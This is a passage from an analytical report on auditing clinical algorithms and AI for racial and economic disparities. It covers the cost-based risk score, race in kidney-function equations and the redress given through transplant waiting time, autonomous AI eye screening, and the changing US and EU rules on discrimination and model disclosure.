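They also trained new models on the hospital's records, without using race, and changed only what the models predicted. The highest-scoring 3 percent of patients were 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. These figures are a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the target. Predicting flare-ups was less effective for finding expensive patients, because the top 3 percent then accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs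 instead of 16.5 percent.

Doctors' final decisions, which hospitals often cite as a safeguard, did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

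This is strong evidence that an audit has to check what a model predicts as well as how accurately it does so. It is weaker evidence for the combined view, because the new target gave no extra weight to disadvantage, and more Black patients qualified simply because they were sicker. Someone who holds the technical-only view can accept all of this and ask for better technical audits.

However, cost is the wrong target only if the programme exists to help the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it was also meant to save money, which made predicting cost a reasonable choice. The records are enough to determine which patients each target would select, but not whether a hospital owes its nurses' time to the patients with the greatest need or may use it where it saves the most money.

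The problem extended beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer on a correction. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed how much the industry had progressed since then in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF.

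### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors usually use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. An equation turns the patient's creatinine level, age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. For about two decades, the standard US equations raised the estimate if the patient was Black. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces this to a 1999 equation that relied on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. The 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159.

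The adjustment mattered most for transplants. A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a donated kidney when her eGFR falls to 20, and waiting time largely determines who gets the next one. Suppose the equation gives 18 before any adjustment for race. A white patient starts building up waiting time immediately, but a Black patient with the same blood test has an eGFR of 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, so her waiting time doesn't start until her kidney function declines further.

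The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based eGFR equations in July 2022. In January 2023 it ordered transplant programmes to look for Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that a programme had to find an old test that gave an eGFR above 20 with the adjustment and 20 or below without it. The network then backdated the patient's waiting time to the date of that test.

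*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* disputes the common view that the 2009 equation for estimating kidney function was plainly wrong. It compares estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. An eGFR of 75 from the 2009 equation corresponded to about the same measured function in Black patients as in others, but the same estimate from the race-free 2021 equation corresponded to very different measured function in the two groups. If this is right, the 2009 equation was calibrated within groups and the 2021 equation is not, so an auditor who relied on calibration would have kept the 2009 equation.

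The results of a recent English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, partly support both sides. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people, but removing the race adjustment from the older equations did not make them significantly less accurate for Black people. There was no evidence of an ethnic difference in accuracy for equations that used cystatin C, a protein less affected than creatinine by muscle and diet. A better blood test may therefore remove much of the conflict, which no choice of fairness metric could do.

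A lower eGFR moves a Black patient up the transplant queue, but it can also keep her from getting the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, which doctors commonly withhold from patients whose eGFR is below 60 because it can damage the kidneys. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study which found that switching from the 2009 to the 2021 equation raised Black patients' odds of being ineligible for the drug by 48 percent and lowered other patients' odds by 27 percent. The study had no direct measurements of kidney function, so it could not show how many of the newly ineligible Black patients would be safer without cisplatin and how many would lose a treatment they could have had.

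The effect depends on the drug. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that the new equation made very little difference to dosing of or eligibility for diabetes drugs in 300 Black patients. For cancer drugs, Costa e Silva and colleagues suggest measuring kidney function directly, or adding cystatin C, when a Black patient's estimate is close to a cut-off.

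The cisplatin result is a good reason to keep redress out of the estimate. Backdating waiting time offers redress by moving a patient's place in the queue without changing her drug doses.

### Giving waiting time back

By June 2025, 21,119 patients had been credited with extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports these figures from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, who followed transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy began. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy took effect, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

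The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the patients with extra time, just over a third, had received a kidney by the end of the study. Some would have had a transplant by then anyway, so this is not the number of transplants the policy caused.

After the initial rise, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for other candidates fell just as fast, so the decline does not show that Black candidates were losing their gains relative to them. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* nevertheless treats the decline as a sign that the gains have stalled. It quotes the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella, who thinks that the policy has now made up for past harm and, perhaps rightly, that getting onto the list remains the main barrier.

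Garimella also emphasises that correcting the injustice did not take transplants away from anyone else. This claim is probably too strong, since a kidney from a deceased donor can go to only one person, and moving one patient up the list moves others down. Black patients made up 31 percent of the candidates. If all their additional kidneys would otherwise have gone to the other 69 percent, the transplant rate for those patients would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. Khazanchi and colleagues instead estimated a rise of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Overall transplant rates were rising during the study, so other patients could keep their previous rate and still get fewer kidneys than they would have without the policy.

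It is less clear whether the policy saved lives. Lyden and colleagues studied 166,099 candidates over 28 months, half of them before the policy and half after. They also found that transplants increased for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between the groups after the policy began. Most patients with extra time were still waiting, so an effect on survival could take longer to appear.

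The correction also missed many of the people it was meant for. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports Jesse Schold's finding that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received extra time, and that the share varied between transplant centres. Some centres may have been better at finding old blood tests. Schold also thinks patients with better access to care probably had more old tests to find.

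Records from a single centre support this. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary blood tests | 104 |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Almost as many patients lacked the paperwork for the correction as received it. A patient who first saw a kidney specialist when her kidneys failed has no old test results, although she may have had the worst care of all. An auditor who compared only Black candidates with everyone else would see that gap narrow but miss the new gap between Black candidates who had the paperwork and those who didn't.

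Even so, this is the clearest case of deliberate redress in the evidence, and it differs in several ways from the accidental shifts in language models' ratings. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) records that the network's board approved the policy unanimously and that programmes had to notify every candidate on their lists before and after reviewing the records. Researchers could measure the delay, but an accountable body decided how to respond, much as the two-stage view proposes. The extra time depended on each patient's own test results and matched the delay the equation had caused, so Black patients whom it had not delayed received none.

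These features also limit what the case can support. The transplant system was repairing a delay that its own rules had caused, which is a much less controversial duty than narrowing gaps caused by poverty or housing. White patients still have the highest transplant rate. In Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, Khazanchi calls for further intervention because other marginalised groups also receive too few transplants. The data show that those gaps exist, but requiring transplant centres to close them needs a separate argument.

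### Eye exams without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. Doctors recommend regular eye exams, but many patients never make the extra trip to a specialist. Autonomous AI systems let patients be examined without that trip. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes during an ordinary clinic visit, and the software gives a diagnosis within the same visit without a doctor checking it.

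*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of AI eye exams in 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. About 35 percent were Black and 47 percent had Medicaid. One group had the AI exam at the clinic, and the other received a referral to an eye specialist and education about why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the other group within six months.

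Random assignment makes this good evidence that the AI exam caused the difference, but the trial is weaker evidence about racial gaps. In the referral group, 10 of about 32 Black participants completed an exam, compared with 6 of about 42 white participants, so Black participants were not behind to begin with. The AI exam raised completion to 100 percent for everyone, the opposite of leveling down, but the trial did not show it closing a gap between Black and white patients.

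The software also raised many false alarms. It reported eye disease in 25 people, but about 15 of them did not have it, judging by the accuracy that Wolf and colleagues estimated from a specialist's review of the images. In the argument over second-best care, both sides have to weigh these false alarms against the care patients would otherwise have had. In the comparison group, 78 percent had no exam within six months. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the software, and US regulators had not cleared the software for patients this young.

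Johns Hopkins Medicine introduced the same software for adults at some of its primary care clinics. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, compared the share of patients with diabetes who had an annual eye exam there with the share at clinics that continued to refer patients elsewhere. More than 17,000 patients were in the system in each year:

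| Patients | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Prefer a language other than English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
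| Least deprived areas | 53.7% | 53.7% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Most deprived areas | 45.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 38.4% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Huang and colleagues found that exam rates rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). The clinics were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The AI clinics served poorer patients, and the pandemic fell between the two years, so something besides the software may explain part of the difference.

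An auditor's conclusions from the results by group depend heavily on the comparison they make. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5, but the AI clinics had only about 200 Asian patients. Black and white patients started out almost level, and by 2021 Black patients were 6.4 points ahead. An auditor checking for equal exam rates would count that lead as a new disparity, though it is not one under Braveman's definition. Black patients may also need the exams more, since those with type 2 diabetes are more likely to develop eye disease.

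Patients who preferred a language other than English seem to have gained little. The AI clinics had only 112 of these patients in 2019 and 130 in 2021, and the confidence interval for the change in their exam rate ran from a fall of 9.1 percentage points to a rise of 14.7. Their rate could have risen more than any other group's, or it could have fallen. To find out, a hospital would have to combine several years of data or ask the patients.

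An eye exam can save sight only if treatment follows. In the trial, 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal result saw a specialist within six months. Those who did not were more likely to be Black and on Medicaid, though the numbers were too small to be reliable. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a screening programme in Rwanda where the software detected 92 percent of cases, but only 53.4 percent of the people referred went to their appointment. If people with and without the disease were equally likely to go, about 49 of every 100 people with the disease would reach a specialist, whereas an audit of the software's accuracy would report the 92 percent detection rate.

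The same review reports that giving people their results immediately, instead of having them wait for a person to grade the images, raised attendance from 39.6 to 51.5 percent. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) lists other points at which patients drop out, such as when the software cannot read their photographs or when hospitals lack the capacity to treat everyone it identifies. Poorer patients can lose out at each of these points even if the software works equally well for them.

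*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt autonomous AI exams. AI could therefore narrow gaps among a clinic's own patients while widening the gap between that clinic and poorer ones. The paper also states that autonomous AI removes racial and ethnic disparities in access, but the Johns Hopkins results do not support a claim that strong.

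Each of these systems analyzes photographs to answer one question about one disease. Their results make it plausible that a language model could improve access in a clinic with few doctors, but a health service should not assume similar gains without its own trial.

### How teams look for unfairness

The Johns Hopkins researchers had records of group membership, so they could find groups that gained little. But developers often struggle to decide which groups to check, as people who built AI products in various industries said in interviews published in 2019. One software engineer expected to learn about unfairness after release, "if someone raises hell online."

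Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) quote these interviews in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, which also reviews 73 studies of fairness in medical AI to see which groups researchers compared. Ninety percent of the studies used demographic groups, mostly defined by sex, race or age. Only 19 percent used social or economic groups, and five looked at income. If a health gap comes mainly from poverty, most of these studies would detect it only to the extent that poverty correlates with race.

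They also examined three tools at Stanford Health Care, where staff assess the ethics, usefulness and cost of AI tools under consideration. One tool predicted which laboratory tests were unnecessary, another screened electrocardiograms for a rare heart condition, and the third predicted which patients would soon return to hospital. Interviewers asked patients, clinicians and developers whether the tool was more likely to harm some people than others.

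Participants identified 11 groups at risk, most of them defined by illness or social circumstances rather than race or sex. This took 20 individual interviews of up to an hour and two focus groups with patients, or at most 22 hours of conversation for three tools. Even a small hospital could probably manage that. But the interviews only show whom people were worried about, so an auditor would still have to check whether the tools served those groups worse.

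Academic fairness research is often further from patients. Two-thirds of the 467 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed used only public datasets, and 43 percent looked for bias without trying to correct it. Family medicine was among the fields with fewer than five studies, even though a family doctor is the first point of contact for many patients. Researchers who work with public datasets can improve audit methods, but they usually have no say over the hospitals where the patients were treated.

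Evaluations in emergency departments come somewhat closer to practice. Saleem and colleagues had enough information on 20 studies to assess how researchers had evaluated a tool. Eight of these studies tested the tool live or prospectively, and two assessed it after its introduction. In one study of 12 emergency departments, less experienced clinicians had more trouble interpreting the software's output. If poorer hospitals rely more on junior staff, their patients may benefit less from a model even if it is equally accurate everywhere. Auditors would have to include the staff in the audit to find this out.

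Some companies now say that they measure equity continuously. Félix Manuel Chinea, head of health equity at the medical technology company Doximity, describes one example in *The Case for Health Equity by Design in Clinical AI* (2026). Doximity uses more than 30 specialised prompts and 150 criteria to give its AI reference tool for clinicians a daily Health Equity Score. The aim is to catch problems such as a description of psoriasis that covers only how it looks on lighter skin.

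This is one company's account of its own product, and it includes neither the scores nor any effects on patients. But the daily check is sensible, because developers update language models often and an earlier audit may no longer apply. Chinea also suggests that an equitable answer is simply a more accurate one. That is true of the psoriasis example, and if it were always true, a company could pursue equity without taking a position on what it owes anyone. It isn't true when the more equitable answer is not the more accurate one, as may be the case with the kidney equation, or when two equally accurate tools help different patients.

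### What patients and the public would accept

When accuracy does not settle the matter, a hospital could ask the people it serves, who can tell it a good deal about a particular tool. In the trial of eye exams, 85 percent of the people who had the AI exam said they were likely to choose one next time, and 57 percent said they were likely to choose an exam by an eye specialist. But these answers do not show how many missed diagnoses in one group they would accept to prevent one in another.

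Surveys on that kind of trade-off suggest that no single answer will satisfy everyone. Shimamoto and colleagues found Americans sharply divided, and Mahamadou and colleagues cite research that found people in China, France, Japan and the United States differed significantly in which fairness metrics they preferred. A developer that sold one model in all four countries could not meet all of those preferences with one metric.

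A hospital committee should want to know what patients think, because it has to give reasons they could accept. But it should not treat the majority's view as proof of what the hospital owes. Patients from a richer district might outnumber those from a poorer one and vote to keep every advantage they have. National guidelines recommended adjusting kidney function estimates for race for years, and wide acceptance did not make the adjustment fair to the patients who waited longer as a result.

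## What laws and official guidance require of an audit

A law shows which duties a legislature or agency has been willing to impose on institutions, but adopting or repealing it does not settle whether those duties are right. US federal rules on unequal treatment in health care changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026, while patients' care needs stayed much the same.

### The US rule on clinical decision tools

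Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210. The rule, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, forbids discrimination through the use of these tools. It also requires "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

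The rule applies to organisations that receive federal assistance, as nearly all US hospitals do, and to HHS itself and the public insurance marketplaces. It does not apply to a developer merely for building or selling a model. Selling software to HHS does not bring a developer under the rule either, because the definition of federal assistance excludes procurement contracts. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* describes the rule as applying to the end users of AI, such as providers, hospitals and insurers.

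A "tool" can be almost anything that supports a clinical decision. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* says the term includes paper flowcharts for triage and tools used to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. An insurer that used Anterior's software for prior authorization would therefore have to comply with 92.210. A program that only schedules appointments probably falls outside 92.210, though Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to the clinic that uses it.

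The duty to identify tools has a large gap because it depends on a tool's inputs. It clearly covers the old kidney equation, which used race. But the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital could have left it off the list. The general ban would still have applied, but the duty to identify tools would not have prompted anyone to examine the score. The duty is also hard to apply to language models. A triage model may have no field for race but still process a nurse's note that describes "a 47-year-old Black male." The rule does not specify whether that description counts as an input variable, so a cautious hospital would assume that it does.

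The rule does not list poverty as a protected characteristic. If a model misses more urgent patients from a poorer district than from a richer one, the rule does not cover the difference unless the districts also differ in race, age or another listed characteristic. It also does not name a fairness metric or require a comparison with how patients fared before the tool was introduced. Someone who holds the technical-only view could easily comply, because the rule requires non-discrimination but does not require narrowing gaps.

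Other parts of the same regulations require more. A hospital has to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care, and it has to pay for interpreters and translators. If it uses machine translation, including a language model, for text where accuracy is essential, such as discharge instructions, a qualified human translator must review the result. The hospital may not require patients to bring their own interpreter, so it could not expect a patient's daughter to translate for its chatbot. Communication with disabled patients has to be as effective as it is with everyone else. These duties require hospitals to do more for patients who need more, which is close to what health equity means, but they cover only language and disability.

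Most of the 2024 regulations have survived so far. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and the court did not remove 92.210. HHS can no longer use the removed provisions against a hospital whose model sends transgender patients for needless mental health assessments, but an audit finding that the model does this would matter as much to those patients as before.

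It is less clear how actively HHS will enforce 92.210. Hospitals had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the duties to identify and reduce risk. Around that time, the American College of Radiology warned that changed priorities, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online compliance resources had made the department's intentions harder to judge.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

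Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. For decades HHS's regulations under it also covered disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects, even if no one intended them. Choosing patients for extra help by their predicted cost is one such rule, and under the old regulations HHS could have investigated it because of its effect on Black patients.

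On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a final rule that ended this liability immediately. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit organisations that serve older people, lists three kinds of provision that HHS removed:

- a ban on criteria or methods that have a discriminatory effect
- a duty on organisations that had discriminated to take affirmative action to overcome the effects
- permission to give special consideration to race, colour or national origin, so that a programme reaches groups it has not served adequately

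The last two bear most directly on reducing disparities. The second legally required organisations with a record of discrimination to repair the harm, and the third allowed a hospital to go further. This is close to the distinction between undoing a harm one has caused and helping to narrow a gap that others created. US health regulators had required the former and allowed the latter, but they have now withdrawn both under Title VI.

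HHS argues that the statute bans only intentional discrimination, so the old regulations went beyond it. It also argues that the regulations gave hospitals and others an incentive to balance their results by race to avoid trouble with regulators. Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's civil rights office, said, "Civil rights laws protect Americans as individuals". HHS was also following a presidential order and the Department of Justice, which had changed its own Title VI rules in December 2025. In that earlier rule, the Department of Justice notes that Congress never amended Title VI to add disparate-impact liability, despite many chances (Federal Register, 2025).

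Critics of the Justice Department's rule dispute its legal basis and fear its consequences. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* calls disparate impact one of the two pillars of Title VI, accuses the department of grossly misrepresenting the law, and expects the full effect on health policy to take years to appear. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that communities lose their means of challenging barriers that look neutral on paper. After HHS and the Department of Education followed the Justice Department, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions* described the change as part of a wider effort to undo programmes for underserved communities. KFF's *HHS's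 Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, published in October 2026, considers what the HHS rule could mean for racial and ethnic health disparities.

HHS's legal argument is serious, since the statute's text does not mention effects. Its practical argument is weaker, because the announcement gives no example of a hospital that balanced its results by race. The critics are right that patients have lost a real protection. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so patients depended on the government to act for them. LeadingAge concludes that people with such a complaint now have effectively no recourse under Title VI.

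A hospital can have a good moral reason to correct an unequal effect even when a regulator lacks the authority to punish it for that effect. But Stannard's principle is a moral claim as well as a legal one, and it resembles the objection that weighting by group treats a patient as a member of a group.

### How far the change reaches Section 1557

An auditor also needs to know whether unequal effects can still violate Section 1557, but the wording supports either answer. One provision requires hospitals to comply with the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so when HHS deleted the effects test from those regulations, it may also have removed it from Section 1557, at least for race, colour and national origin. But under the next paragraph, these specific prohibitions do not limit the general ban on discrimination. LeadingAge reads the July change as applying only to Title VI.

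It was already unsettled whether Section 1557 allows disparate-impact claims. In *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV challenged an insurance plan that made them use mail-order pharmacies. They argued that the requirement cut them off from a pharmacist's advice and threatened their privacy, so a neutral rule fell hardest on disabled people. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, explains that the case ended at the Supreme Court without settling the question.

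A hospital therefore cannot assume that an unintended racial gap is either lawful or unlawful. It still has reasons to measure one. The duties in 92.210 remain, and a hospital cannot reduce the risk from a tool without finding out how the tool treats different groups. HHS also says it will keep considering statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it decides whether discrimination was intentional. If a hospital knew of a large gap and could not explain why it kept the tool, its own audit might be used against it. Some hospitals may respond by not measuring gaps.

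### Which weights an auditor can use

Weighting by race is legally riskier than measuring by race. An auditor who reports that a model misses more urgent cases among Black patients has only described the model. A committee that then adds points to Black patients' ratings has treated individuals differently because of their race, and HHS could well call that intentional discrimination. The permission for special consideration is gone, so the hospital has one less text to cite in its defence. HHS (2026) announced in September that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in Duke's medical school admissions. That case concerned students rather than software, but it shows that the department is using both laws.

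Section 1557 still lets a hospital take voluntary steps to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation in its programmes, as long as the steps are "nondiscriminatory". That probably allows an evening clinic in a district with few doctors, but probably not extra points for race.

Hospitals can avoid much, but not all, of this risk by weighting something other than race. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* describes Justice Department guidance from July 2025 on "unlawful proxies", which are neutral criteria that an organisation deliberately uses as a substitute for race. On that reading, the same weight could be lawful in one hospital and unlawful in another, depending on why each adopted it.

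| Basis for extra weight | Legal question in the US | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Is this intentional discrimination? | Has this particular patient lost out? |
| Severity of illness | Does the measure count against older or disabled patients? | Do the records understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor? |
| Deprivation | Did the hospital choose it as a substitute for race? | Does a score for a neighbourhood describe the person who lives there? |
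| Distance from care | Did the hospital choose it as a substitute for race? | What about people who live nearby but cannot travel? |

Illness looks like the safest basis for a weight, because triage is meant to treat sicker patients first. But measuring illness by the years of life a patient stands to lose favours the young, and Section 1557 also bans discrimination by age.

Whether an audit can lawfully give extra weight to deprivation or distance depends more on the recorded reasons for doing so. Suppose a committee finds that urgent patients who live more than an hour from the hospital are twice as likely to die if staff mistakenly send them home, because they cannot easily come back. It can give those errors more weight and cite the deaths as its reason. If its minutes say instead that it chose distance because the remote villages are mostly Black, it has recorded evidence for a legal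 case against it. It seems morally odd that the reason should matter this much when exactly the same patients might benefit, but the requirement usefully makes committees say what the extra weight is meant to prevent.

Changing what a model predicts is also easier to defend legally than changing its scores. A hospital that had its software predict illness instead of cost, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, could defend the change as correcting a bad measure, since the change would have been right even if every patient had been white.

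### What developers have to disclose

A hospital's audit of a model it buys is limited by the information it can get about that model. Since January 2025, federal certification rules have required suppliers of electronic health records to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they provide. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

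Both requirements end on December 28, 2026. The federal office for health information technology (ONC) had proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove this list, which it calls the "model card", along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven, but it still removes the model card. ONC's final rule, also titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce burden and support innovation, and HHS expects savings of $1.55 billion.

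According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC proposed removing the model card requirement because clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first reason is probably true but mostly irrelevant, because a hospital's purchasing committee might read a description of training data even if clinicians don't, as some commenters said. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal.

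The last reason is close to circular. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to find out which of their tools use race, sex or age as inputs. If a hospital did not build a tool, it has to get this information from the developer, whom the rule does not bind. ONC has therefore cited the hospitals' duty as a reason to stop requiring developers to supply the information hospitals need to meet it. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that Epic, a large supplier of health records software, has promised to keep providing the documentation voluntarily. Smaller developers have not made this promise as a group, and a small hospital has little power to make them provide it.

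Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization gives some idea of what a hospital could miss. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the approval rate to 84 percent. The software's suppliers are paid partly from the savings on denials, and the model card included who pays for a tool. The public learned about these reversals only because a campaign group sued for the records. The figures do not show whether any group of patients fared worse, so an auditor would have to ask for that information separately.

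Hospitals can put the lost requirements into their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) provides sample clauses, an equity checklist to complete before buying a tool, and criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model. The four imperatives are to govern before deployment, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. Runquist addresses health system leaders because they decide what to buy, which gives them the most direct influence over whether a tool narrows or widens disparities.

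This goes further than federal law, which does not require hospitals to make disparities visible. Runquist draws on the framework of Rajkomar and colleagues and offers a tiered version for small hospitals and those that serve poor patients, which partly addresses the concern that they cannot run a full audit. But this is only advice, and a national supplier may refuse a rural clinic's request for an extra clause.

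### Colorado, Texas and California

State laws differ most over intent. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the act, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. An audit for Texas law could therefore be narrow, and the act does not require anyone to reduce disparities. Health care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

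Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful unequal impact. It also required regular impact assessments. The act covered health care but exempted many recommendations that a clinician has to act on. It did not require organisations to repair existing disparities. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and continued to debate its scope, so a hospital in Colorado should check the version in force before relying on the 2024 text.

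California has narrower laws for particular uses of AI. One covers health insurers that use AI to review requests for treatment. They must consider the patient's own clinical history, apply the tool fairly and equitably, and leave decisions about medical necessity to a licensed clinician. The law also bans direct and indirect discrimination that violates other laws. Another law requires clinics to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read the message. An auditor could easily check whether each message has its label, but the label does little for a patient who cannot read it.

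### Europe, accreditation and the World Health Organization

Unlike the US rule 92.210, the European Union's AI Act binds developers directly. It classes emergency triage software and many AI medical devices as high-risk. Developers of these systems have to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They also have to tell deployers, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. US hospitals will soon have to negotiate with developers for that information. The act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they cannot detect or correct bias without it.

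Deployers also have duties under the EU AI Act. Before using a high-risk triage system, a public hospital must assess which groups the system could harm and what staff will do if harm occurs. These rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

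Separate EU law on racial equality covers health care and bans indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. HHS has just removed a similar idea from its Title VI rules. A triage model with an unintended unequal effect could therefore cause more legal trouble for a hospital in Lyon than for one in Houston. But the EU rules aim to prevent discrimination, so a hospital has probably complied if its model leaves an existing gap unchanged for reasons the hospital can justify.

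The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends that hospitals assess tools for risk and bias, check that they suit the patients the hospital serves, and monitor them after launch. The guidance is voluntary, but it could matter more than that suggests, because hospitals pay close attention to their accreditor and it covers some of what the federal certification rules are leaving uncovered. It addresses whether a tool works for everyone, but not the disparities that existed before the tool was introduced.

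The World Health Organization comes closest to asking for narrower gaps. In its 2021 principles for AI in health, it calls for inclusiveness, equity and systems that encourage the widest possible equitable access. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images and other data as well as text, recommends that governments require independent audits after release for models used on a large scale. The auditors should publish their results and report outcomes and impacts separately by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Such an audit would look at what happened to patients, as the outcome-based measures do. The WHO cannot compel anyone to do this, and it leaves governments to decide how large a remaining gap to accept.
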